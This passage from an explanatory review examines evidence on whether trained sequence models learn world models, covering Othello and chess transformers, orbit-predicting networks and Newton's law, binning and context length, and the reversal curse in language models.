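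One example involves four adjacent squares, A4 to D4. If a player has just taken A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, one neuron shifts the model's estimate of B4, C4 and D4 towards that player's color. This happens regardless of who owned B4 and C4, so the shift is sometimes wrong and later layers have to correct it. The rule also works only for those squares, whereas a person would apply one rule to every line on the board.

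The researchers found something similar in how the model chooses legal moves. Of the 1,036 arrangements of discs along a line that can make a move legal, about 75% were each detected almost perfectly by a single neuron in the later layers, which usually also detected other arrangements that permit the same move. Disabling these neurons made the model slightly less likely to choose the relevant move. The researchers couldn't rule out that the network also had a more compact algorithm.

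This approach suits a transformer's limited number of layers. A person takes the previous board and updates it after each move. Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer can't reuse its finished result like that, so updating the board move by move would take as many layers as the game has moves, up to 60. Othello-GPT has only eight layers, so it has to work out the current board from the whole list of moves in a few steps.

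Many narrow rules can still combine to produce an accurate representation of the board, and the editing experiments show that the network's moves depend on that representation. So I would not count the bag of heuristics as evidence against a world model, at least if "world model" just means a usable record of the state.

 

The network has to learn each rule separately, so it may lack the rules for rare positions. The researchers suggested that this might explain its remaining illegal moves, but they had not checked.

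The model may also use shortcuts. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about move 30, it often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the first one where they could read the whole board correctly. Late in the game, few squares are empty and many of those are legal moves, so a simpler calculation may be enough. Editing the model's representation of the board at this stage still reduced the errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the model does still use it.

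### The inductive bias probe

These experiments all test a network on the task it was trained on. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests how a network learns a new task from a small amount of data. If the network organizes what it learns around the board, a new fact about one position should carry over to every other order of moves that produces the same position, but not automatically to different positions.

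Their inductive bias probe has a simple form for worlds with a finite number of states:

1. Give each state a random label, 0 or 1, so that all sequences leading to the same state share a label.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 labeled sequences.
3. Record the copy's predictions for other sequences.
4. Repeat with new random labels, for 100 copies in all.

The probe produces two scores:

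R-IB (respecting state) = share of same-state pairs that get equal predictions

D-IB (distinguishing state) = 1 − share of different-state pairs that get equal predictions

Take the door with a lock, which is closed after both "open, close" and "lock, unlock" but locked after "lock". Suppose that four fine-tuned copies make these predictions:

| Copy | "open, close" | "lock, unlock" | "lock" |
|---|---|---|---|
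| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Three of the four copies make the same prediction for the two sequences that leave the door closed, so R-IB is 0.75. The prediction for "lock" matches the one for "open, close" in three copies and the one for "lock, unlock" in two. That makes five matches out of eight, so D-IB is 0.375. Because the labels are random, even a perfect learner would give two different states the same label half the time, so its D-IB would be 0.5. The researchers therefore rescale both scores so that 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. The example then scores 0.5 for R-IB and 0.75 for D-IB.

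They applied the probe to five kinds of network, each with and without pre-training on 20 million Othello games. Unlike the transformer, the other four process a game one move at a time and update an internal record.

| Network | R-IB, no pre-training | R-IB, pre-trained | D-IB, no pre-training | D-IB, pre-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.708 | 0.703 | 0.843 | 0.624 |
| RNN | 0.228 | 0.632 | 0.990 | 0.797 |
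| LSTM | 0.438 | 0.563 | 0.681 | 0.610 |
| Mamba | 0.303 | 0.682 | 0.929 | 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.468 | 0.653 | 0.896 | 0.694 |

If the rescaling is linear, the pre-trained transformer gave the same prediction for two sequences with the same board about 85% of the time, and for two sequences with different boards 69% of the time. Without pre-training, the figures were 85% and 58%. Learning to predict Othello moves made the transformer no better at recognizing identical boards and worse at telling different ones apart, even though its top moves were legal 99.9% of the time.

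But the test is narrow. Its positions came from 210 ten-move openings, all using the same ten squares in different orders. Vafa and colleagues chose them so that a network couldn't identify a board just from which squares had been played. Pre-training helped a great deal on more natural questions. When fine-tuned to judge whether black or white had more discs, the transformer was right 95.6% of the time with pre-training and 75.4% without.

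The paper also claims that networks with better probe scores do better on such questions, but the correlations in its data are negative. It combines the two scores as R-IB / (1 − D-IB) and reports the correlation with accuracy without its sign. Recalculating from the ten networks gives −0.48 for the question about which color has more discs and −0.96 for one about discs on the edges. The RNN without pre-training strongly influences these correlations, because its nearly random predictions give it a D-IB of 0.990 and therefore a very large combined score. The probe measures how a network generalizes from a few arbitrary labels, but these results don't show that it predicts how useful the network will be.

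### Why prediction rewards merging boards

Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks were grouping boards by their legal moves. They fine-tuned pre-trained networks to output the full board and found that many of the incorrectly predicted boards had the same legal moves as the true board. The networks had often recovered enough of the board to find a legal move, but not all of it.

A single row of four squares shows how this can happen. Suppose it runs up to the edge of the board and contains one of these two arrangements:

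- empty, yours, mine, mine
- empty, yours, mine, yours

In both cases, the player to move can take the empty square because doing so traps the disc next to it. The last disc doesn't affect the legal moves in this row, though it may matter later through its column or diagonal.

Suppose two boards differ only in such a disc and have the same eight legal moves. In random games, each move has probability 1/8 on both boards, so the lowest possible loss on either is log 8, or about 2.08. A network can reach that loss without distinguishing the boards. It needs the difference only on a later move, when a transformer can still work it out from the full list of moves. Computing the whole board at every step therefore does little to lower the next-token loss. A similar effect may explain why the Manhattan model gives intersections with the same legal turns similar internal directions.

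The inductive bias probe provides some evidence for this explanation. The transformer's D-IB was 0.458 for pairs of different boards with the same legal moves and 0.625 for pairs with different legal moves, so it was more likely to merge boards that had the same legal moves. But the overall score was 0.624, almost the same as the second figure, which implies that only about 1% of pairs had exactly the same legal moves. Most of the merging must therefore have involved boards with different legal moves. Those boards may still have had similar legal moves, but the published scores don't measure that.

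### Searching for illegal moves in chess

Merging two states causes no errors until a game reaches a position where the difference between them matters, and ordinary test games may seldom reach one. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) therefore search for legal chess games that lead a model to choose an illegal move. They call a model sound if it chooses a legal move after every legal sequence, so a single counterexample proves it unsound.

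The search program plays White and the model plays Black. After ten opening moves from the training data, the program checks how much probability the model would give to each illegal reply to each of White's legal moves. It then plays the move whose most likely illegal reply has the highest probability. Suppose White has three legal moves, and the most likely illegal replies to them have probabilities of 2%, 30% and 10%. The program plays the second. If the model still replies with a legal move, the program searches again. The program wins if the model makes an illegal move or wrongly predicts that the game has ended.

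Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 transformers, each with 86 million parameters, on six sets of chess games. Three sets contained random legal games. The others came from a collection of high-quality games (Millionbase), from the chess engine Stockfish, and from people playing on the website Lichess. They trained some models with ordinary next-token prediction and others to spread their probability evenly over all legal continuations, which teaches the rules more directly.

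The table shows how often each model moved legally in ordinary test games and how often the search succeeded. These results are for a version of the search that adds up the probabilities of all illegal replies instead of using only the largest.

| Training games | Legal moves, next-token | Search success, next-token | Legal moves, all-moves objective | Search success, all-moves objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
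| Random, 500,000 | 96.3% | 100% | 95.4% | 100% |
| Random, 2 million | 99.1% | 99.9% | 98.6% | 99.9% |
| Random, 10 million | 99.9% | 99.4% | 99.9% | 96.7% |
| Millionbase, 500,000 | 96.4% | 100% | 96.7% | 100% |
| Stockfish, 8 million | 99.8% | 64.4% | 99.9% | 98.5% |
| Lichess, 16 million | 99.9% | 48.1% | 99.98% | 95.1% |

None of the models was sound. The program found an error in 95% of games against a model that moved legally 99.98% of the time in ordinary play. For the next-token model trained on 10 million random games, about half of the original search's successes came from the model ending the game too early rather than making an illegal move.

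The success rates in the table also depend on how long the games last, so they are probably misleading as evidence that real games teach the rules better than random ones, or that training on all legal moves is harmful. When White played random legal moves, games against the next-token Lichess model lasted about 50 moves on average, and 11% ended in an error. Games against the Lichess model trained on all legal moves lasted about 132 moves, and 91% ended in an error. The first model has learned to imitate people who are trying to win, so it probably finishes most games before it would make an error. The second does not favor any legal move over another and often plays past 150 moves, the length of the longest games in its training data. Balogh and Jelasity found that many models suddenly became unreliable at that point.

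Other results support this interpretation. Among models trained on 10 million random games, those trained with the all-moves objective lasted an average of 81 moves against the original search, while those trained with next-token prediction lasted 52. The next-token Lichess model's apparent strength also depended on familiar openings. The original search beat it about 39% of the time after openings from its training data, but 67% when each side had first made 10 random moves, and 86% after 30 each. More training data reliably made models harder to beat. Repeating the experiments with 24 models based on the LLaMA architecture led to the same conclusions.

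Balogh and Jelasity's results also cast doubt on whether chess models use the boards that probes find in them. They trained some models to predict the next token and report the board at the same time. For the model trained this way on 10 million random games, the reported board was almost perfect in ordinary play, but the original search still succeeded 97.6% of the time. They also chose White's moves to induce errors in the board probe. When this led that model to make an illegal move, the move was also illegal on the probe's board in about 95% of cases, so the information needed to reject it was usually present.

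The apparent conflict with the Othello edits may arise because the experiments targeted different layers. The chess probes read the last layer, where a model may already have finished using the board to choose its move, while the Othello edits began in the middle layers. Training a model to report the board may also produce a separate copy that the rest of the network does not use. Editing the board representation in the middle layers of the chess models would help show whether they use it to choose moves.

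## Planetary orbits: accurate forecasts without the law of gravity

A board game has a finite number of positions, and people invented its rules. Planetary motion is continuous, and its rule took centuries to find. In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler described each planet's path as an ellipse with the sun at one focus. This predicted the planets' positions very well, but it applied only to orbits. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law that also covers tides and falling objects:

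F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²

Here F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. In the paper that introduced the inductive bias probe, Vafa and colleagues asked whether a transformer that matches Kepler's accuracy in predicting orbits also learns something like Newton's law.

### Forecasting ten million solar systems

They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and one to ten planets. The simulation ignored the planets' pull on each other because the planets were so light. Each system became a sequence of 1,000 observations, each giving the x and y coordinates of one body. A token at the start showed whether the observations were a week or six months apart.

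A transformer that predicts tokens needs a finite vocabulary, so the researchers cut each coordinate into about 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token. The coordinates run from −50 to 50 astronomical units (1 AU is the distance from the Earth to the sun). Each bin is therefore about 0.014 AU (2.1 million kilometers) wide, more than five times the distance from the Earth to the Moon. With two tokens per observation, the training set came to 20 billion tokens.

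The transformer had 109 million parameters, and its forecasts for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999. R² is the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. When the model forecast 100 steps ahead from its own predictions, its squared error was about a thousandth of the error from repeating the last known position.

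### Asking the model for forces

Kepler's and Newton's laws give the same positions for a planet that orbits a star undisturbed, so accurate forecasts can't show which of the two a model resembles. Vafa and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the model to output the force on each planet. Force is a simple function of the masses and positions, so a model that already relied on Newton's law should need only a few examples to learn it.

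They first used the eight planets of our solar system, giving the model the true force at 1% of the positions. The model predicted the forces elsewhere poorly, and many pointed in the wrong direction. For comparison, they built an oracle with access to the true masses, positions and velocities. It found the two labeled examples with the most similar states and used their forces. Even this crude method worked well, so the examples contained enough information to predict the forces.

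The researchers then fine-tuned the model to predict the strength of the force, using a larger set of 10,000 solar systems, and used symbolic regression to look for a formula that matched its output. A symbolic regression program combines the variables (here m₁, m₂ and r) with operations such as addition, division and sines, and keeps the formulas that fit the data well without being too complicated. The researchers repeated the search on five samples of solar systems, which they called galaxies.

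| Sample | Formula that best matched the model's forces |
|---|---|
| Galaxy 1 | (sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

For the oracle, the same search found Newton's law in every sample. Under Newton's law, moving a planet from 1 AU to 10 AU cuts the force to a hundredth. Three of the transformer's five formulas don't contain the distance, so under those the force would not change.

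Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it builds a different law for each sample. But the formulas probably mean little. Symbolic regression always returns a formula, and if the predictions follow no simple rule, it may return a different odd one each time. The safer conclusion is that the predicted forces did not follow Newton's law.

The oracle also had the advantage of receiving the masses directly. A light planet's mass hardly affects its path, so the transformer could not easily infer it from the coordinates. But this doesn't explain why the distance was missing from the formulas. The researchers also trained another transformer on 10 million pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both bodies move noticeably and their paths reveal the ratio of their masses. The search then returned F ∝ m₁ / eʳ. This force weakens with distance, but far too quickly. Between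 1 and 10 units, it falls to about one eight-thousandth of its initial strength.

In an appendix, Vafa and colleagues describe a similar experiment with three large language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These models took their examples from the prompt instead of from fine-tuning, and they did not recover Newton's law either. Their training text contained that law many times over, and any of them could state it on request. So the gap here was probably in applying knowledge in the weights to an unfamiliar list of numbers. The result is now more than a year old and may not hold for current models. At the time, Vafa said that even for basic mechanics "there seems to be a long way to go", according to MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*

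### Did fine-tuning erase the physics?

Fine-tuning changes the network it is supposed to test. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that the orbit model did contain information about forces and that the fine-tuning destroyed it. They repeated the experiment with a transformer of the same size, but also left a copy of the network unchanged and trained a linear probe to read the force from its activations. They tested the fine-tuned network and the probe on 50 sets of unfamiliar solar systems.

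| Method | Correlation with true force | Average percentage error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw coordinates | 0.45 | 65.2% |
| Linear probe on the unchanged network | 0.91 | 24.5% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 | 45.3% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 81.5% |

The first two rows show that the network had already done much of the computation of forces, because the probe did much worse from the coordinates alone. The researchers found that fine-tuning mainly changed the deeper layers, where it weakened the encoding of speed and distance but not of mass. They attribute this to narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the mass of the sun, so the network could reduce its error without keeping its more general knowledge.

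This is a serious objection to treating the fine-tuning results as a measure of what the model has learned, but it probably doesn't explain all of those results. In the larger experiment by Vafa and colleagues, the stars ranged from 0.5 to 5 solar masses, and the formulas were still wrong. Internò and colleagues also list a learning rate of 0.001 for fine-tuning, five times the rate that worked best in the original solar-system test. A higher rate makes larger changes to the network and could have done more damage.

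Their evidence for Newton's law is also weaker than the correlation suggests. The best formula they recovered from the probe was 0.1/r² plus a residual term made of sines. The simplest formula on their list was 1 / (1/r + 1.16), which gives a force that grows with distance. On the real solar system, the probe's correlation fell to about 0.4 for Venus, and its error for Uranus was about 70%.

The two results are compatible if the network encodes forces approximately but doesn't build on that encoding when it learns a new task. The gap would then be in how the network uses its knowledge. Internò and colleagues did not test whether the forecasts themselves depend on the encoded forces. That would require editing the encoded forces and checking whether the planet's predicted path changes, as other researchers did with the discs in Othello and the taxi's position in Manhattan.

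Fine-tuning can also make a model look better than it is. In a supernova simulation, where the networks predicted badly, a linear probe on the best network reached a correlation of only about 0.2 with the true energy. Fine-tuning the whole network raised the correlation to 0.71, presumably because it taught the network to predict the energy.

### Seven thousand unrelated bins

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) accept that the orbit model failed to learn Newton's law. They identify three features of the training, starting with the bins, that may have prevented it.

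A transformer looks up a vector, called an embedding, for every token it receives. These vectors start out random, so the embeddings of two adjacent bins are at first no more alike than those of two bins on opposite sides of the solar system. The network has to learn from the data which bins are neighbors. The loss doesn't help directly, because it depends only on the probability given to the correct bin. It is the same whether all the remaining probability goes to an adjacent bin or to one 80 AU away.

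To see how much of the map the model had learned, Liu and colleagues searched the embeddings in its published weights for directions that matched the true x and y coordinates. The best fit had an R² of about 0.86 for each coordinate. Because the bins are spread evenly over 100 AU, this corresponds to a typical error of nearly 11 AU, more than Saturn's distance from the sun. When the researchers plotted a circular orbit as it appears in the embeddings, it broke up into four fuzzy clouds, one for each quarter of the circle.

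They then measured how the quality of the map depends on the number of bins and the amount of data. For this they used a much simpler problem, small transformers that predict a point moving back and forth along a line. The results fit this formula closely:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · D^(−1.15) · V^(1.33)

D is the number of training tokens and V is the number of bins. With 128 bins and 12,800 tokens, for example, 1 − R² is about 0.006. With 512 bins and the same data, it rises to about 0.039, because each bin appears less often. To keep the map equally good, D has to grow as V^(1.33/1.15), or roughly V^(1.16). Four times as many bins therefore need about five times as much data, and 16 times as many need about 25 times as much. The experiments varied bins and data by a factor of 16 each, so the 25-fold figure goes slightly beyond what they tested.

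The formula doesn't fit the original orbit model. For 7,000 bins and 20 billion tokens, it predicts a 1 − R² of about one ten-millionth, but the measured value was 0.14. Liu and colleagues did find that improvement slowed sharply in larger experiments, with up to 100 million tokens. A shortage of data alone is therefore unlikely to explain the poor map. Once the later layers can use untidy embeddings, tidier ones may do little to reduce the loss.

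This also weakens their claim that a poor map is a "deal breaker" for learning gravity. Poor embeddings make the task harder but not impossible. The orbit model's forecasts were accurate to about the width of a bin, so its later layers must have recovered positions far more precisely than the embeddings suggest. The probe results of Internò and colleagues support the same conclusion.

Binning is also common outside astronomy. *OAT* (2026), a paper on robot control, describes it as the most common way to turn a robot's movements into tokens. *How Should Transformers Encode Numeric Values in Electronic Health Records?* (2026) notes that binned values fit into an ordinary transformer without any change to its design, but that binning loses precision and may lose information about the size of the values.

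There are also ways to keep the bins and restore some of the lost structure. *Discrete Tokenization Unlocks Transformers for Calibrated Tabular Forecasting* (2026), which predicts runners' race times, gives partial credit to bins near the correct one during training. It also proposes, as future work, a similar blend for the input:

embedding of x = Σ wᵢ(x) · eᵢ

where eᵢ is the vector for bin i, and the weight wᵢ(x) falls off along a bell curve with the distance from x to the center of the bin. If the curve's standard deviation is one bin width, a value at the center of a bin takes about 40% of its embedding from that bin and 24% from each neighbor. Nearby values then have similar embeddings from the start.

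### Noise in the training context

Liu and colleagues preferred to have the network read and predict coordinates as ordinary numbers instead of bins. Vafa and colleagues also tried this but found that bins worked better, seemingly because small errors build up over a long forecast. Rounding to a bin removes some of these errors and keeps the planet within the range of the bins. Without bins, the predicted planets often fell into the sun or flew off into space.

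The solution was to add random noise to the past positions during training while keeping the true next position as the target. The network learns to predict well from a slightly wrong history, like the one it has when it forecasts from its own output. To test this, the researchers simulated single planets around a fixed star, gave the network 50 positions and had it generate the next 50. A moderate amount of noise worked best, because too little let errors accumulate and too much hid the orbit.

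With the best noise level, predicting numbers directly beat predicting bins at every amount of training data, even with the best number of bins. Without noise, predicting numbers directly could do worse than bins when there was plenty of data, which explains why Vafa and colleagues, who had a lot, concluded that bins work better.

### Two positions or a hundred

The network became fully Newtonian only after a third change, which limited its input to the last two positions instead of the last 100.

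Two positions are enough because Newton's law determines a planet's acceleration from its present position, and the previous position shows how fast it is already moving. For a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

next = 2 · current − previous + acceleration · Δt²

Take a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1, in units where its acceleration is also 1, with a time step of 0.2. If it is now at (1, 0), its previous position was (0.980, −0.199). Without gravity, it would continue in a straight line to (1.020, 0.199). Gravity pulls it inwards by 1 × 0.2² = 0.04, to (0.980, 0.199), which agrees with the true position to three decimal places.

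Liu and colleagues used linear probes to look in the networks for the gravitational force and for the geometry of the orbit, meaning the length, width and orientation of the ellipse.

| Positions the network can see | Force (R²) | Ellipse (R²) | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 | larger |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 | smaller |

They call the network given two positions a Newtonian model and the one given 100 positions a Keplerian model. The change from one to the other was gradual as the number of positions increased. A network given a long stretch of the orbit can apparently fit an ellipse to it and continue the curve, so it has less need to represent the force.

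The Keplerian network also made more accurate forecasts. The researchers attribute this to its resistance to noise, and a simple calculation supports their explanation. In the example above, where the planet's speed is 1, an error of 0.01 in one of the two positions changes the apparent speed by up to 0.01/0.2 = 0.05, or 5%, and this error carries over into the forecast. Fitting an ellipse to 100 positions averages out most such errors.

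### When the better predictor has the less general model

If developers choose between these two networks by prediction error, they will choose the one that represents the law of gravity less precisely. The change that produced a more Newtonian network made its forecasts worse, so this is a stronger warning than cumulative Connect-4, where learning the state would have reduced the loss by a tiny amount.

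Whether the Keplerian network has a world-model gap depends on the domain. For a single planet orbiting a known star, the ellipse and the planet's place on it determine the planet's position and velocity, and vice versa. A network that represents the ellipse accurately and moves the planet along it at the right speed therefore has no gap in that domain. A gap appears only in a wider domain, such as one where a second planet comes close or a spacecraft fires its engine. The path then stops being an ellipse, but Newton's law still applies.

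Liu and colleagues did not test their networks in such situations. They speculate that a network must learn the mechanism to generalize far beyond its training data. The Newtonian network was trained only on single planets around one kind of star, and it would probably need more training before it could handle a third body. But it already represents the force, which such training could reuse.

The experiment was also simpler than the original in important ways. It used one time interval instead of two, and the star always had the same mass and stayed in the same place. In the solar systems of Vafa and colleagues, the star's mass varied tenfold. Two positions show a planet's velocity but not its acceleration, so a network would need at least three to tell a heavy star from a light one. Shortening the context also builds in the researchers' prior knowledge that the next position depends only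 on the present position and velocity.

The probes similarly depend on prior knowledge. Liu and colleagues could look for force because Newton had already found the law. If the law were unknown, nobody would know which quantity to probe for, and the network would not output it unprompted. Like Internò and colleagues, they did not edit the network's representation of force to check whether its predictions depend on it.

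The data can also fit more than one law. Yuan and Liu (2026), in *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?*, compare gravity with a force that grows in proportion to distance, like the pull of a spring. If both forces have strength 1 at radius 1, a planet can circle at that radius at speed 1 under either law, so even an endless, perfectly accurate recording of that orbit could not show which law produced it.

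Releasing the planet from rest at radius 2 can distinguish the two laws, which more recordings of the circular orbit cannot do. Gravity would accelerate the planet at 1/4, and the spring-like force would accelerate it at 2. After 0.4 units of time, its distances from the center under the two laws would differ by about 0.14. If each measurement has a typical error of 0.1, one release is enough to identify the right law about 75% of the time, and averaging nine releases raises that to about 98%.

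This can't be the reason for the original failure, because those training orbits had many sizes and shapes. A spring-like force would give every orbit around a given star the same period and put the star at the center of the ellipse. Neither was true of those orbits. The data were sufficient to identify the law of gravity, but the network could predict the orbits without representing that law precisely.

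### Adding physics to the training

Besides shortening the context, adding training signals is another way to push a network towards physics. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) added such signals to a transformer of about the same size, keeping the 7,000 bins, the long context and next-token prediction. They used 100,000 simulated orbits instead of the original 10 million. Each network then saw 32 positions of a planet and forecast the next 128.

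For one addition, they trained the network to report the planet's angular momentum, which stays constant throughout an orbit. This constancy is the modern form of Kepler's second law, by which a planet moves faster when it is closer to the sun. For another, they gave positions relative to the star. Some versions also learned to predict how their internal representation of a planet would change from one moment to the next, much like next-latent prediction. The "pairwise" version had an extra component that computed a likely movement from the distances and relative motion between the bodies.

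| Version | Squared position error (AU²) | Drift in angular momentum |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction only | 1.08 | 0.92 |
| With angular momentum | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| Relative positions | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Relative positions, predicting internal changes | 0.14 | 0.73 |
| Relative positions, pairwise component | 0.06 | 0.61 |

Learning to report angular momentum appears to help a great deal, even though the network doesn't use the report when it forecasts. The comparison is noisy because the plain version's error varied enormously between training runs. With five runs of each version instead of three, the average error was 0.86 for the plain version and 0.14 for the version with angular momentum, which had the lower error every time. But when both versions received the planets' velocities and masses as input, the averages were 0.23 and 0.14, and angular momentum helped in only three of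 the five runs. So some of the benefit probably came from the extra information in the training signal.

The table also shows that more accurate forecasts don't always come with more correct physics. The pairwise version had by far the smallest position error, but its angular momentum drifted more than that of the simpler version with relative positions. When Christou and colleagues fine-tuned the networks on a few force labels, the version that predicted its internal changes learned the direction of the force best, although it had the worst drift of the three that used relative positions.

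Even that version did not learn the force's direction well, although the network already had the planet's position relative to the star and the force points the opposite way, toward the star. The average cosine of the angle between the predicted and true forces was 0.54, compared with 0.34 for plain next-token prediction and 1 for a perfect answer. A cosine of 0.54 corresponds to an error of about 57 degrees.

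## Facts learned in one direction: the reversal curse and two-step questions

Unlike the taxi, board-game and orbit networks, which each learned a single small domain, a large language model learns facts about millions of people, places and works. It can predict text about them well and still lack a simple kind of consistency. A person who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space can also answer the question "Who was the first woman to travel to space?" *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) showed that a language model often can't answer such reversed questions. If its training text only says "A is B", it doesn't automatically learn to answer who B is.

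### Invented celebrities and real parents

Berglund and colleagues invented their facts so that no model could have seen them in the other order during earlier training. They used GPT-4 to write names and descriptions of fictitious celebrities, such as Uriah Hawthorne, the composer of "Abyssal Melodies". They made three sets of 30 facts. In one set the name always came before the description, and in another the description always came first. In the third, each fact appeared in both orders, in separate documents, to help the model learn that such facts can be reversed. They worded each fact 30 ways in each order its set used, which produced 3,600 short documents in total.

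They then fine-tuned GPT-3 on the documents and asked it about the one-directional facts in new wordings. These are the results for the largest version, with 175 billion parameters:

| Order in training | Correct when asked in the same order | Correct when asked in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50.0% is lower partly because a description is harder to match exactly than a name. The zeros might have hidden partial learning, so the researchers also compared probabilities. In 12 fine-tuned models of four sizes, the correct name was no more probable than one picked at random from the invented names. Llama-7B failed in the same way, and increasing the dataset to 40,000 documents did not help.

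Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 about the parents of 1,000 real celebrities. It named a parent 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When they gave it the parent and asked for the child, it succeeded for only 33% of the pairs, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name her son.

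The GPT-4 result is weaker evidence than the results with invented facts, because the researchers didn't know what was in GPT-4's training data. Its developers may also have trained it to avoid revealing personal information. But the Llama-1 base models, which had no such training, were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

All these models are more than three years old. The 33% is a poor guide to current models, whose training text may well mention more of these parents before their children. But the fine-tuning result also holds for some newer, small models. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) reports close to 0% accuracy on reversed facts, including facts about invented celebrities, for Gemma-3 4B, a Google model from 2025. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues,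 2026) reports 0% on invented married couples for Llama-3.2-1B.

### What the loss leaves out

If "A", "is" and "B" are one token each, the next-token loss on the sentence "A is B", before averaging, is

loss = −log p(A) − log p("is" | A) − log p(B | "A is")

The last term trains the model to produce B after A, but no term trains it to produce A after B. A training step may therefore change what the network associates with Uriah Hawthorne without changing what it associates with "Abyssal Melodies", since the second change would not reduce the loss on this sentence.

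The knowledge isn't missing altogether. By Bayes' rule,

p(A | B) ∝ p(B | A) · p(A)

A program could therefore put each invented name in front of "is the composer of Abyssal Melodies", check the probability the model assigns to the title, and choose the name with the highest result. If the model had learned the fact in the forward direction, this search should find Hawthorne. But a network that has to answer at once doesn't carry out such a search, so it can use the fact only to get from the name to the title.

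The reversal curse seems to come mainly from word order, rather than from a failure to understand inverse relations such as "parent of" and "child of". *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) draws this conclusion from controlled experiments that separate the two explanations. When the training data gave facts in both orders, accuracy in the two directions was nearly identical.

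This also explains how the gap can stay hidden. Large collections of text probably give most well-known facts in both orders, so a model can answer both questions without inferring one order from the other. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue that even trillions of tokens don't remove the problem, because a few facts appear very often and most appear rarely. They propose training on every text twice, the second time with the word order reversed but names left intact. The sentence about Hawthorne would become "Abyssal Melodies of composer the is Uriah Hawthorne". On reversal tasks, this did far better than standard training with the same amount of computation.

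### Hiding the name

Another remedy is to change the training objective to masked language modeling, which hides some of the tokens in a text and trains the network to fill them in from the words on both sides. Hiding A in "A is B" trains the network to produce A from B, which ordinary next-token prediction on the same sentence does not do. A left-to-right model can get similar training if each sentence comes after a copy of itself with some words blanked out. If A is blanked out in the copy, the model still reads B there before it has to predict A.

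Coda-Forno and colleagues compared these methods. In their simplest test, small networks trained from scratch learned 20 relations among 1,000 made-up entities. Nearly all the facts appeared in both directions, and the researchers tested the reverse of 200 facts that had appeared in only one direction. The other tests used pretrained models, with either comparisons between nonsense words or the invented celebrities as data.

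| Test | Next-token prediction | Masked language modeling | Left-to-right with a masked copy | Masking, but never hiding A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple relations | near 0% | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense words | near 0% | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | near 0% | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The difference between the two masking methods on the language tests may come from other differences between the models rather than from the objective. The masked language model was BERT-Large, with 340 million parameters, while the left-to-right model was Gemma-3 4B.

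Reversal failed completely when the researchers hid other words but never A (last column). Masking therefore seems to help because it trains the network to predict A, not because seeing both sides of a sentence gives the network a more general grasp of the fact.

Coda-Forno and colleagues also conclude that the network stores the two directions as separate entries. The activations for a fact and its reverse were far apart, and a linear classifier, given the step from one fact to another, could not tell whether the second was the reverse of the first. The distance alone is weak evidence, because the researchers measured the activations at the point where the network answers. A network about to output "Hawthorne" should be in a different state from one about to output "Abyssal Melodies", even if both answers draw on shared knowledge. The classifier's failure is better evidence against a general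 reversing operation, though it rules out only a linear one.

### Why masked diffusion models suffer less

Masked diffusion models are language models that write by filling in blanks in any order instead of from left to right. They have a milder form of the reversal curse, and the usual explanation is that their training hides words at random. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) consider this explanation incomplete in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*. Hiding A in "A is B" teaches the model to find A when B is to the right of the blank. In the question "B is ...", B is to the left of the blank, and the training objective alone doesn't explain why learning the first task would help with the second.

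Their explanation separates what the network stores from where it looks. In a network with one layer, the support that B gives to A as the missing word is

support = α · Y(A, B)

Y(A, B) is the strength of the stored link from B to A, and α is the share of attention that the blank gives to B. In most current designs, the position of a word affects α but not Y. Suppose that training on "... is B" has raised Y(A, B) to 6. If α is 0.5, the support for A is 0.5 × 6 = 3. In the reversed question α might be only 0.3, but the support is still 1.8. A left-to-right model trained on "A is B" strengthens Y(B, A), a separate number, so it has no stored link from B to A for answering the reversed question.

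This fits with the separate entries that Coda-Forno and colleagues describe, one for getting B from A and another for getting A from B. But each entry can work with either word order.

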